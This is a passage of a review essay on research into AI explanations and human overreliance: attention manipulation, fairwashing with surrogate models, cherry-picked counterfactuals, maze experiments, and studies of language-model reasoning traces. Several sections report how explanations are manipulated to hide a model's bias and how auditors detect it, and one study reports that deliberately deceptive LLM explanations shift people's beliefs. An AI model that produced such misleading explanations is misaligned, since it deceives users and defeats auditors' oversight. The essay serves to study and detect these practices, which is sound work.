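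It could do this because this kind of network applies attention to its internal record of each word, which also contains information about nearby words. Information about "Ms." can therefore reach the prediction through a neighbouring word that looks harmless when highlighted. Pruthi and colleagues confirmed this with a similar network that identified people's gender from their biographies. The network was still right more than 99% of the time after they set its attention to pronouns to zero.

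Each student looked at 50 predictions with each of three sets of highlights and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The third set came from another method of altering attention, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, which mostly highlighted a single uninformative word.

| Highlights | Predictions that students thought gender had influenced | Average rating of the highlights |
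|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
| Altered by Pruthi and colleagues | 0% | 2.67 |
| Altered by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |

Although the drop from 66% to 0% is large and the students agreed almost perfectly, they were doing little more than reporting whether the highlights included gendered words. The instructions said the highlights marked the words thought to be responsible for the prediction. The "no" option read "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction", which was a reasonable answer when no gendered word was highlighted.

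The 0% is weak evidence of deception because the students also answered "no" every time for the third set of highlights, even though they gave those highlights the lowest possible rating. Their ratings are a better sign of whether they believed an explanation, and they rated the highlights from Pruthi and colleagues nearly as high as the originals. With three raters, however, the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student.

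The 66% is not ground truth either, because nobody knows how many of the 50 predictions gender influenced. Removing the gendered words lowered accuracy by only about three points, so the true share could be well below two-thirds. The original highlights might have made gender look more important than it was.

The technical result is much stronger than the user study result. It shows that even weights taken directly from a model can misrepresent what the model uses.

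### The same predictions with different highlights

A 600-person experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues gives a better idea of how such a change in highlights affects people. It used biographies of professors and teachers from the same collection and compared highlights on gendered words, highlights on job-related words and no highlights.

The researchers used logistic regressions for both models to make sure that both sets of highlights were faithful. But since everyone saw the same predictions, the experiment also suggests what a company could gain by replacing revealing highlights with innocent-looking ones.

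Altered highlights could make a biased model look much fairer, since people who saw job-related words highlighted rated the AI about a point fairer. But the rating averaged three questions, one of which asked whether it was fair for the AI to consider the highlighted words. Answers to that question would probably have differed between the groups whatever people thought of the AI as a whole.

The effect on behaviour is harder to interpret. Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. However, the ratings were not randomly assigned, and participants gave them only after making their decisions. Those who had often disagreed with the AI may have called it unfair for that reason.

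Gallaga reports a much smaller difference, 4.5 percentage points, in the randomized comparison between the two sets of highlights. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Innocent-looking highlights would therefore improve people's opinion of a biased model considerably but increase their reliance on it only slightly.

The AI was wrong about six of the 14 biographies, so participants had errors to correct. But people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode significantly more of the AI's correct recommendations than people who saw no highlights did (p = 0.012).

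People who saw job-related words highlighted corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than people who saw no highlights (p = 0.011), leaving more male teachers labelled as professors. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in who benefited from the errors.

### Detecting a manipulated explanation

High fidelity does not show that a surrogate is honest, even if the fidelity persists for a new group of complainants or after the company updates its model. In the 2019 experiments, surrogates tailored to one group had slightly lower fidelity on new people. In the larger 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity stayed about the same for new people and for other black boxes.

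They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. A wide range shows that the company could have chosen a flattering surrogate, but not that it did.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for detecting fairwashing, which compares the surrogate's mistakes in the two groups. In the invented loan example, all the surrogate's mistakes about men are wrongful rejections and all its mistakes about women are wrongful approvals. This is suspicious because a surrogate built honestly should make similar kinds of mistakes about both groups.

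Even an honest surrogate usually makes the model look somewhat fairer than it is. Let T be the share of people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves, and F the share of people rejected by the model whom the surrogate approves. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

Suppose T is 0.9 and F is 0.1. The surrogate approves 45 of the 50 men the bank's model approved and five of the 50 men the model rejected, for a total of 50. It approves 27 of the 30 women the model approved and seven of the 70 women the model rejected, for a total of 34. The gap in approval rates shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, although nobody intended it.

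Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible unless the model is fair. This is slightly too strong, because a surrogate whose mistakes cancelled out within each group would show the model's true gap between groups. But their analysis means that an auditor cannot infer dishonesty just because a surrogate looks fairer than the model.

In tests on income, reoffending and bank-marketing data, the groups differed much more under manipulated surrogates than under unmanipulated ones. The researchers also simulated a company that knew about the test and tried to pass it. The company's surrogates still had gaps above 10 percentage points, so it could no longer make the model look almost perfectly fair. This is an improvement, but a surrogate with a gap of 11 points would still make a model with a gap of 25 look fairer than it is.

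The test needs only the model's decisions about people in each group, not access to the model. An auditor with those decisions can already calculate the model's gap between the groups, so the test is most useful for showing that a company's explanation should not count as a defence.

Feature attributions need their own safeguards, since Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a biased model can also fool common methods such as LIME and SHAP. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated this result on criminal records, then multiplied the two methods' scores, which revealed the bias more reliably than either method alone. However, it tested the combined score only against models built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. A dishonest company that knew about the combined score would try to build a model that fools it, and the paper leaves this harder test to future work.

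A company could also make its model look fair by changing the model's answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies how auditors can use what they already know to guard against such manipulation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that for explanation methods that meet certain natural conditions, there are datasets and models for which the explanations cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. The survey notes that explanations can still be useful in audits, because such cases may not be common.

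A true explanation can also deceive. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. In their fictional example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The bank claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest facts, so by its own rule it should have told her about her sex instead.

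Hinns and colleagues used census data to simulate a company that avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. The company claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. An auditor who had its code and checked ten people would have found nothing wrong. Among 100 people, the company had passed over an explanation with fewer changes in eight cases.

When the company instead claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's circumstances, ten people were enough to expose it. Explanations often tie on the number of changes, which lets a company choose among them, but usually only one is closest.

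Detection is harder if the auditor does not know the random settings the company used. The explanation software searches partly at random, so its results vary from run to run. In 25 of 100 comparisons, runs that avoided changing sensitive facts needed fewer changes on average than runs that could change any fact, so the company's explanations would have looked better than honest ones.

Hinns and colleagues also prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the auditor can assume nothing about the model, the explanation method or the ranking. This is an extreme case, so the simulations matter more in practice, although the reported ones mostly used one dataset and one family of explanation software. An auditor who can run the model could change the applicant's gender and run it again, which would reveal what the company was hiding, though it would not prove cherry-picking.

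Because detecting misleading explanations after the fact is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures and reproducible explanations. A company that sees all the candidate explanations before choosing how to rank them can pick a ranking that favours the one it wants. Requiring it to fix its method and ranking in advance, as researchers do when they preregister an experiment, would prevent this.

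## Mazes and other experiments where explanations helped or changed nothing

A misleading explanation works best on people who cannot easily check it. An explanation that lets people check the AI's answer can greatly reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed this in five studies of maze puzzles with 731 people recruited online, published as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

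### Mazes with a route drawn through them

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could find the mistake.

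In the first study, 170 people solved small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes, and another 170 solved large ones (50 by 50). Half of each group saw the highlighted route. The published paper shows overreliance rates only in graphs, but an earlier workshop version, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), gives the coefficients of a statistical model. The table converts these coefficients into the chance that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer on a typical maze.

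| Estimated chance of accepting a wrong answer | AI's answer only | Answer with highlighted route |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium maze | 20% | 9% |
| Large maze | 67% | 27% |

Only the result for large mazes is clear. The odds of accepting a wrong answer on them were 5.7 times as high without the route as with it (95% interval 2.4 to 15.8). In an exploratory analysis, the route also made people more accurate overall on these mazes.

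On small mazes, people accepted almost no wrong answers even without seeing the route, so showing it could hardly reduce that number. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that explanations would make no difference on easy tasks, and they count this result as support. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". The researchers recruited 170 new people and compared them with those who had seen the highlighted route in the first study. On both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written directions as with the highlighted route. In an exploratory analysis, people with written directions did not differ measurably from people with no explanation. Since the directions described the same kind of route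 as the highlighted line, the difference between the two formats probably came from the effort of following the directions.

In the third study, the researchers tried to make the mistakes on large mazes more obvious. For 16 people the highlighted route stopped at the wall, and for another 15 it turned blue after crossing the wall. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong answer, but the group made only about 45 decisions on wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could be a few per cent. The colour change also came close to telling people that the AI was wrong, and software that can detect where a route breaks the rules could withhold the answer instead.

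### Weighing effort against mistakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by arguing that people choose the option that seems to offer the most for the effort, though not necessarily consciously. Someone can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone, and easy enough that avoiding a mistake is worth the effort.

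The researchers put this in words, but a simple version of the second condition is

c < p × b

Here c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, and b is the value of a right answer. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth up to ten cents of effort. If a right answer pays one cent, the limit is a fifth of a cent. The real limit is somewhat lower, because a person who finds a mistake still has to look for the right exit.

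In the fourth study, 114 participants solved large mazes, earning one cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at the lower payment (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). The highlighted route again reduced overreliance.

This study is the best evidence that people weigh effort against mistakes, because the researchers changed the reward without changing the type of maze or explanation. A simpler interpretation of the earlier studies is that people notice a mistake more often when a line through a wall makes it visible.

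In the fifth study, 76 people chose between receiving 100 credits with the AI's answer alone and fewer credits with the answer and an explanation. The smaller amount was raised or lowered after each choice to find the point at which the person valued both options equally. According to the workshop version's coefficients, people solving medium mazes gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted route but only about seven for written directions. People placed a higher value on the explanations that had reduced overreliance, although 25 credits were worth only 2.5 cents.

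The cost-benefit account also explains some cases where explanations did not help. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they did not help in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because people could easily judge the reviews themselves, and because checking the law-school arguments took as much effort as answering the questions. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

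However, the evidence for the account comes from a single task, which the researchers adopted after another had failed. They had preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the explanation highlighted the answer. The effects looked small, so they stopped both studies early and did not publish the figures. They suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy. In one of the studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who saw the hard version without highlights mentioned skimming, scanning or searching the text. The researchers' suspicion is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the results.

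Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations. Participants had practised with feedback before the test, and the highlighted route always showed whether the AI was right. Most explanations given to doctors or lenders cannot show this.

### What an explanation lets people verify

Fok and Weld make a stricter claim, that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare the useful cases to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long search to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a large network so that no connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

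Even a poor AI can help if people can recognise its right answers. Suppose an AI labels images correctly 10% of the time, and a person working alone gets 80% right. If the person accepts every correct label and ignores the rest, their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

A path through a maze allows this kind of check. An unbroken path proves that the exit is right, but a path that crosses a wall rules out only that route. The explanation would be less useful if the question were which of three exits was nearest, because a path to the AI's choice doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that people would then need to see the shortest path to all three.

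Whether highlighted text helps depends on the question. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects is not enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. To be sure, a person has to read the rest of the review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

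A list of patient features usually helps even less with checking a prediction. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and the explanation lists the patient's age, fever and low oxygen level. A doctor can confirm all three, and they may really have influenced the model, but the patient could still have a different illness.

Such a list can still expose a bad reason. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung-cancer model that highlights something outside the lung. But they think this will rarely help, because a model often makes mistakes for believable reasons. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then a doctor who rejects its answer makes a mistake. Even a doctor who correctly rejects the answer has to make the diagnosis from scratch. And when the outcome depends partly on chance, as with whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can fully verify a prediction.

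By this argument, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation that misreports how the AI reached its answer is good enough if it lets people confirm the answer. A complete, accurate list of the model's weights may not help them do that. Fok and Weld make this claim only about individual decisions. Someone deciding whether to approve a whole model, like the law students in the bail study, still needs to know how it works.

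Fok and Weld support their argument by tallying 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's predictions in five tasks, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people and the AI together also did better than either alone when no explanations were shown. The two groups differ sharply, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The test would be stronger if independent raters judged the explanations before an experiment.

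In the abandoned Wikipedia studies, highlighting the answer in a reference text seems to have made little difference, even though it should make the answer easy to verify. This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument. The cost-benefit account explains the result better, because an easy check adds little when people can quickly find the answer themselves.

### Making people commit, wait or ask

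People may also accept a wrong answer without looking at an explanation that could have exposed it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, interrupting quick decisions to make people think. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

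A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. When it failed, it recommended replacing a different ingredient. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and showed how much each suggested replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar the flavour would be. A careful participant could notice when the main source of carbohydrates was missing from the list.

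Some designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs made people choose an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice. Each participant tried two of the designs.

| Average across meals | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it recommended | – | 64% | 48% |
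| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: accepted its whole suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove (p = 0.003). For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. When the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people who had no AI.

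Forcing also failed to improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the gain on those meals would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points if nothing else had changed, but it rose by only one. A rough calculation suggests that when the AI was right, the share of people who removed the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%. Part of the effect may have been a general reluctance to accept advice, as with several kinds of explanation.

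Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but not significantly. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most clearly from forcing, but they were also the ones who liked and trusted these designs significantly less.

Every design with AI advice in this experiment included an explanation, so we can't tell from the results whether forcing works by making people read explanations. Making people wait or commit to an answer might reduce overreliance just as much when they see only the AI's answer.

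Leaving out part of an explanation may be another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected short texts. People can check the answers in both tasks, so the result may not carry over to diagnoses or loan decisions.

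### Experiments that found no clear effect

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that explanations had no noticeable effect on when people trusted the AI. Participants used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. To bring participants' accuracy closer to the AI's, the researchers told them how many out of ten people with each characteristic, such as a particular occupation, earned that much.

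Explanations did not seem to warn people when a prediction was uncertain. The researchers had thought they might, because no single feature would stand out in those cases. Showing the AI's confidence did lead people to trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but this was not enough to improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need to know something the AI does not, so that they can correct its mistakes.

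*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study of a different kind of explanation. Its 121 participants decided whether to lend money to 12 applicants, with advice from an AI that was right about eight of them. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. Another also saw how much money the AI expected them to gain or lose with each choice, and the third saw how important each feature was to the model.

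| Group averages | Recommendation only | With predicted gain or loss | With feature importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 62.0% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Correct decisions | 65.9% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

The difference between 62.0% and 70.9% was not significant (p = 0.14), and neither was the difference in accuracy (p = 0.70). People who saw predicted gains and losses also accepted slightly more of the right recommendations, which would explain why their accuracy hardly changed. The increase in agreement came mostly from cases where the AI predicted a loss, perhaps because people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it.

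These null results are only weak evidence that the explanations had no effect on overreliance, because each group had about 40 people. By a rough calculation, predicted outcomes could have changed overreliance by anything from a two-point fall to a 19-point rise, and feature importance could have lowered or raised it by up to about 11 points. The feature scores also described the model as a whole, so they were the same for every applicant and could not have shown which recommendations were wrong.

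Confidence results are mixed too. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice made people slightly more confident, but there was no evidence that adding explanations raised their confidence further. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. Their confidence changed significantly over the three stages and ended higher. But their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, well below the AI's usual accuracy of about 76%. Judging from the reported statistics, the experiment had only about 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

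### Pooled results

On average across experiments, explanations seem to add little to the AI's answer. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that people performed better with an AI's answer and explanation than with no AI, but found no improvement over the answer alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to this gap.

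Both averages combine cases of right and wrong advice, so opposite effects on the two could cancel out, as in the invented example of 100 cases. Berger and colleagues separated the two in their reanalysis but found no clear overall pattern.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of explanation. Eighteen of the 29 tasks in Fok and Weld's tally used feature importance, and only one used a path through a maze. If the pooled experiments have a similar mix, their average mainly shows that highlighted words and feature scores add little, and it is weak evidence against explanations that let people check the answer.

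## Experiments that repeat the test with language-model reasoning

Few of the pooled experiments tested explanations written in fluent sentences, as language models write them. Since 2023, researchers have repeated the older designs with this kind of text instead of highlights. People usually agreed with correct answers more often when they read reasons for them. Several papers also conclude that the text made people accept more wrong answers, but the evidence is less consistent.

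### Sentences against heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison. Its 85 participants were mainly doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

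Participants saw 20 X-rays with the AI's answer alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each set came from a different AI, but the same classifier made all the predictions. A smaller model, rather than a chatbot, wrote the explanations. It had learned from radiologists' reports, so it described the location, size and severity of a finding much as a radiologist would.

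Across all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both text and a heat map.

These comparisons show that text did worse than other explanations, but not that it did worse than no explanation. The paper reports harm relative to the AI's answer alone only for some of the wrong advice. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can still score well, for example by correctly describing a shadow that has a different cause. When the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation scored well, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they read the text than if they saw no explanation. The paper's summary that text leads to "severe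 overreliance" is stronger than this result supports.

Text also had an advantage over heat maps when the AI was right but its explanation was poor: people were 6.6 points more accurate with text. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they read text, and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other types of explanation. Text therefore seems to have made people somewhat more likely to agree with the AI in general, as the explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment.

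Participants liked the text explanations best. On average, they ranked the AI with heat maps last, below the AI with no explanations, and thought it was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. Yet when the AI was wrong, they did better with heat maps than with text.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) found no clear effect of either text explanations or highlights. They asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about a short passage. Half of the answers were wrong. People judged 67.5% of the answers correctly with ChatGPT's explanations and 72.5% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had about 15 people, and the researchers say the study was too small to detect modest effects. The text and highlight groups also answered different questions, so their scores are not comparable.

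### Checking facts with a chatbot's help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with a chatbot. It is now mostly of historical interest because the experiment used GPT-3.5. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. For each claim, ChatGPT read ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote a short explanation of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

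| Claims judged correctly | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate with its explanation than with no help.

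Si and colleagues had no group that saw only ChatGPT's verdict, so the fall from 49% to 35% may not be due to the reasons it gave. The two-sided explanations have the same problem, because people who read arguments for and against a claim saw no verdict to defer to. Having no verdict helped them when ChatGPT would have been wrong, but lowered their accuracy by 14 points when it would have been right.

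Text that argued both for and against a claim could still mislead readers. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he was third, so a reader with no other source could not tell which was true.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a supposed AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words written by GPT-4o, three links to sources, both, or neither.

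| Agreed with the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more natural. The results in the table therefore come from an unusual test, in which accepting the right answer often meant giving up a first guess.

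Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The increase for right answers is well established (p = 0.002). For wrong answers, a rough calculation from the number of participants gives a range from a two-point fall to an 11-point rise. The result is consistent with a general increase in agreement, but is only modest evidence that explanations made people accept more errors.

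On their own, links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as explanations are supposed to do, and the two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002). People clicked a link only about 28% of the time, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. Links let people check an answer against a source, which Fok and Weld consider essential.

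Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, this comparison rests on only three questions, and they may have differed from the others in other ways because the researchers had not introduced the contradictions deliberately.

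Explanations written to deceive can mislead people more than a wrong answer alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after an AI's feedback. Labelling a false headline "true" raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding GPT-3's argument raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). Logically invalid arguments were less persuasive.

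### Reasoning traces on exam problems

The explanations in these experiments were short justifications of a finished answer. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, is longer and may include false starts, repeated checks and phrases such as "But wait". Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such traces help people spot wrong answers.

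They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the reasoning but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people:

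- One group saw only the answer.
- One also saw the full reasoning trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show.
- One saw a one-sided explanation, for which another model had to argue that the answer was correct.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
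|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

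People who saw traces were just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw two-sided explanations, although the paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that improved this ability. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Their d′, which measures how well people separate correct advice from incorrect, comes to about 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided explanations, compared with 0.16 for people who saw the answer alone.

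Traces made people more likely to accept right answers. Two-sided explanations did so to a lesser extent, but they also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Two-sided explanations would therefore be preferable where accepting an error is especially harmful.

The paper's introduction states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the results, this share was highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with traces and 43.9% with one-sided explanations.

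These differences are imprecise because each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, and the paper's tables of results include no significance tests. Even if the judgments were independent, the 14.6-point increase in right answers accepted with traces could be from about 2 to 28 points, and the change in wrong answers accepted could be from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. By the same calculation, the 3.8-point rise with one-sided explanations and the 7.3-point fall with two-sided ones could each be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made several judgments.

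The experiment is therefore weak evidence that traces help and no evidence that they harm. One-sided explanations had the worst results on wrong answers, but participants found them the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They called them helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the actual traces, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards.

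Confusing traces may have made people more wary of the answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

The two-sided explanations were less informative than they sound. For a calculus problem that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer mostly listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, and identified no actual mistake. Text like this could lower acceptance just by reminding people that answers can be wrong, but people who read it still accepted more right answers than the answer-only group did.

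### Finding a mistake in the steps

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested whether people can find a mistake in the intermediate steps of a reasoning trace, and whether the format matters. Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for errors in all six versions of a problem.

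| Format | Located the planted error | Reported an error in a correct version | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |
| Most common of several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |

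Plain steps worked best, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. The advantage in locating errors is fairly large, since the percentages fit 21 of 22 people locating them with plain steps and 12 of 21 with plans. The difference in false alarms is much less certain, because 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two people and five people. Only two of the formats included planted errors in the factual problems, so the rows do not all compare the same material.

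This is encouraging evidence that people can use written reasoning to find errors, but the task made it easier than usual. Participants knew they were looking for a mistake, and they could compare several versions of the same solution. Lim and colleagues also planted only errors in one identifiable step, such as a wrong sum. A chatbot user isn't told to look for an error, and the mistake may be something the text leaves out.

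### How written reasoning differs from highlights

A clinician who sees a heat map has to decide whether the highlighted areas support the diagnosis, whereas written reasoning usually explains how the evidence supports the answer. Kim and colleagues point out that their explanations give reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model produced that answer. The one-sided explanations for the exam problems are an extreme case, because the model that wrote them had instructions to defend any answer it received.

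The older findings on highlighted words may therefore underestimate how persuasive written reasoning can be. They may also underestimate its usefulness, since a reader can find a contradiction or an arithmetic error in an argument but not in a highlight. The experiments include examples of both persuasion and usefulness.

Most of these experiments showed people a fixed piece of text, although users of a chatbot can also ask it questions. Explanations seem to make people less inclined to ask, even when a question might expose an error. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question for Theta. When the answer was wrong and came without links, 65.3% of those who saw only the answer wrote one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation.

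In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations and the messages that users sent next. When an answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it, 28.7% of the replies asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The other users did not necessarily accept the answers blindly, since they may have checked them elsewhere.

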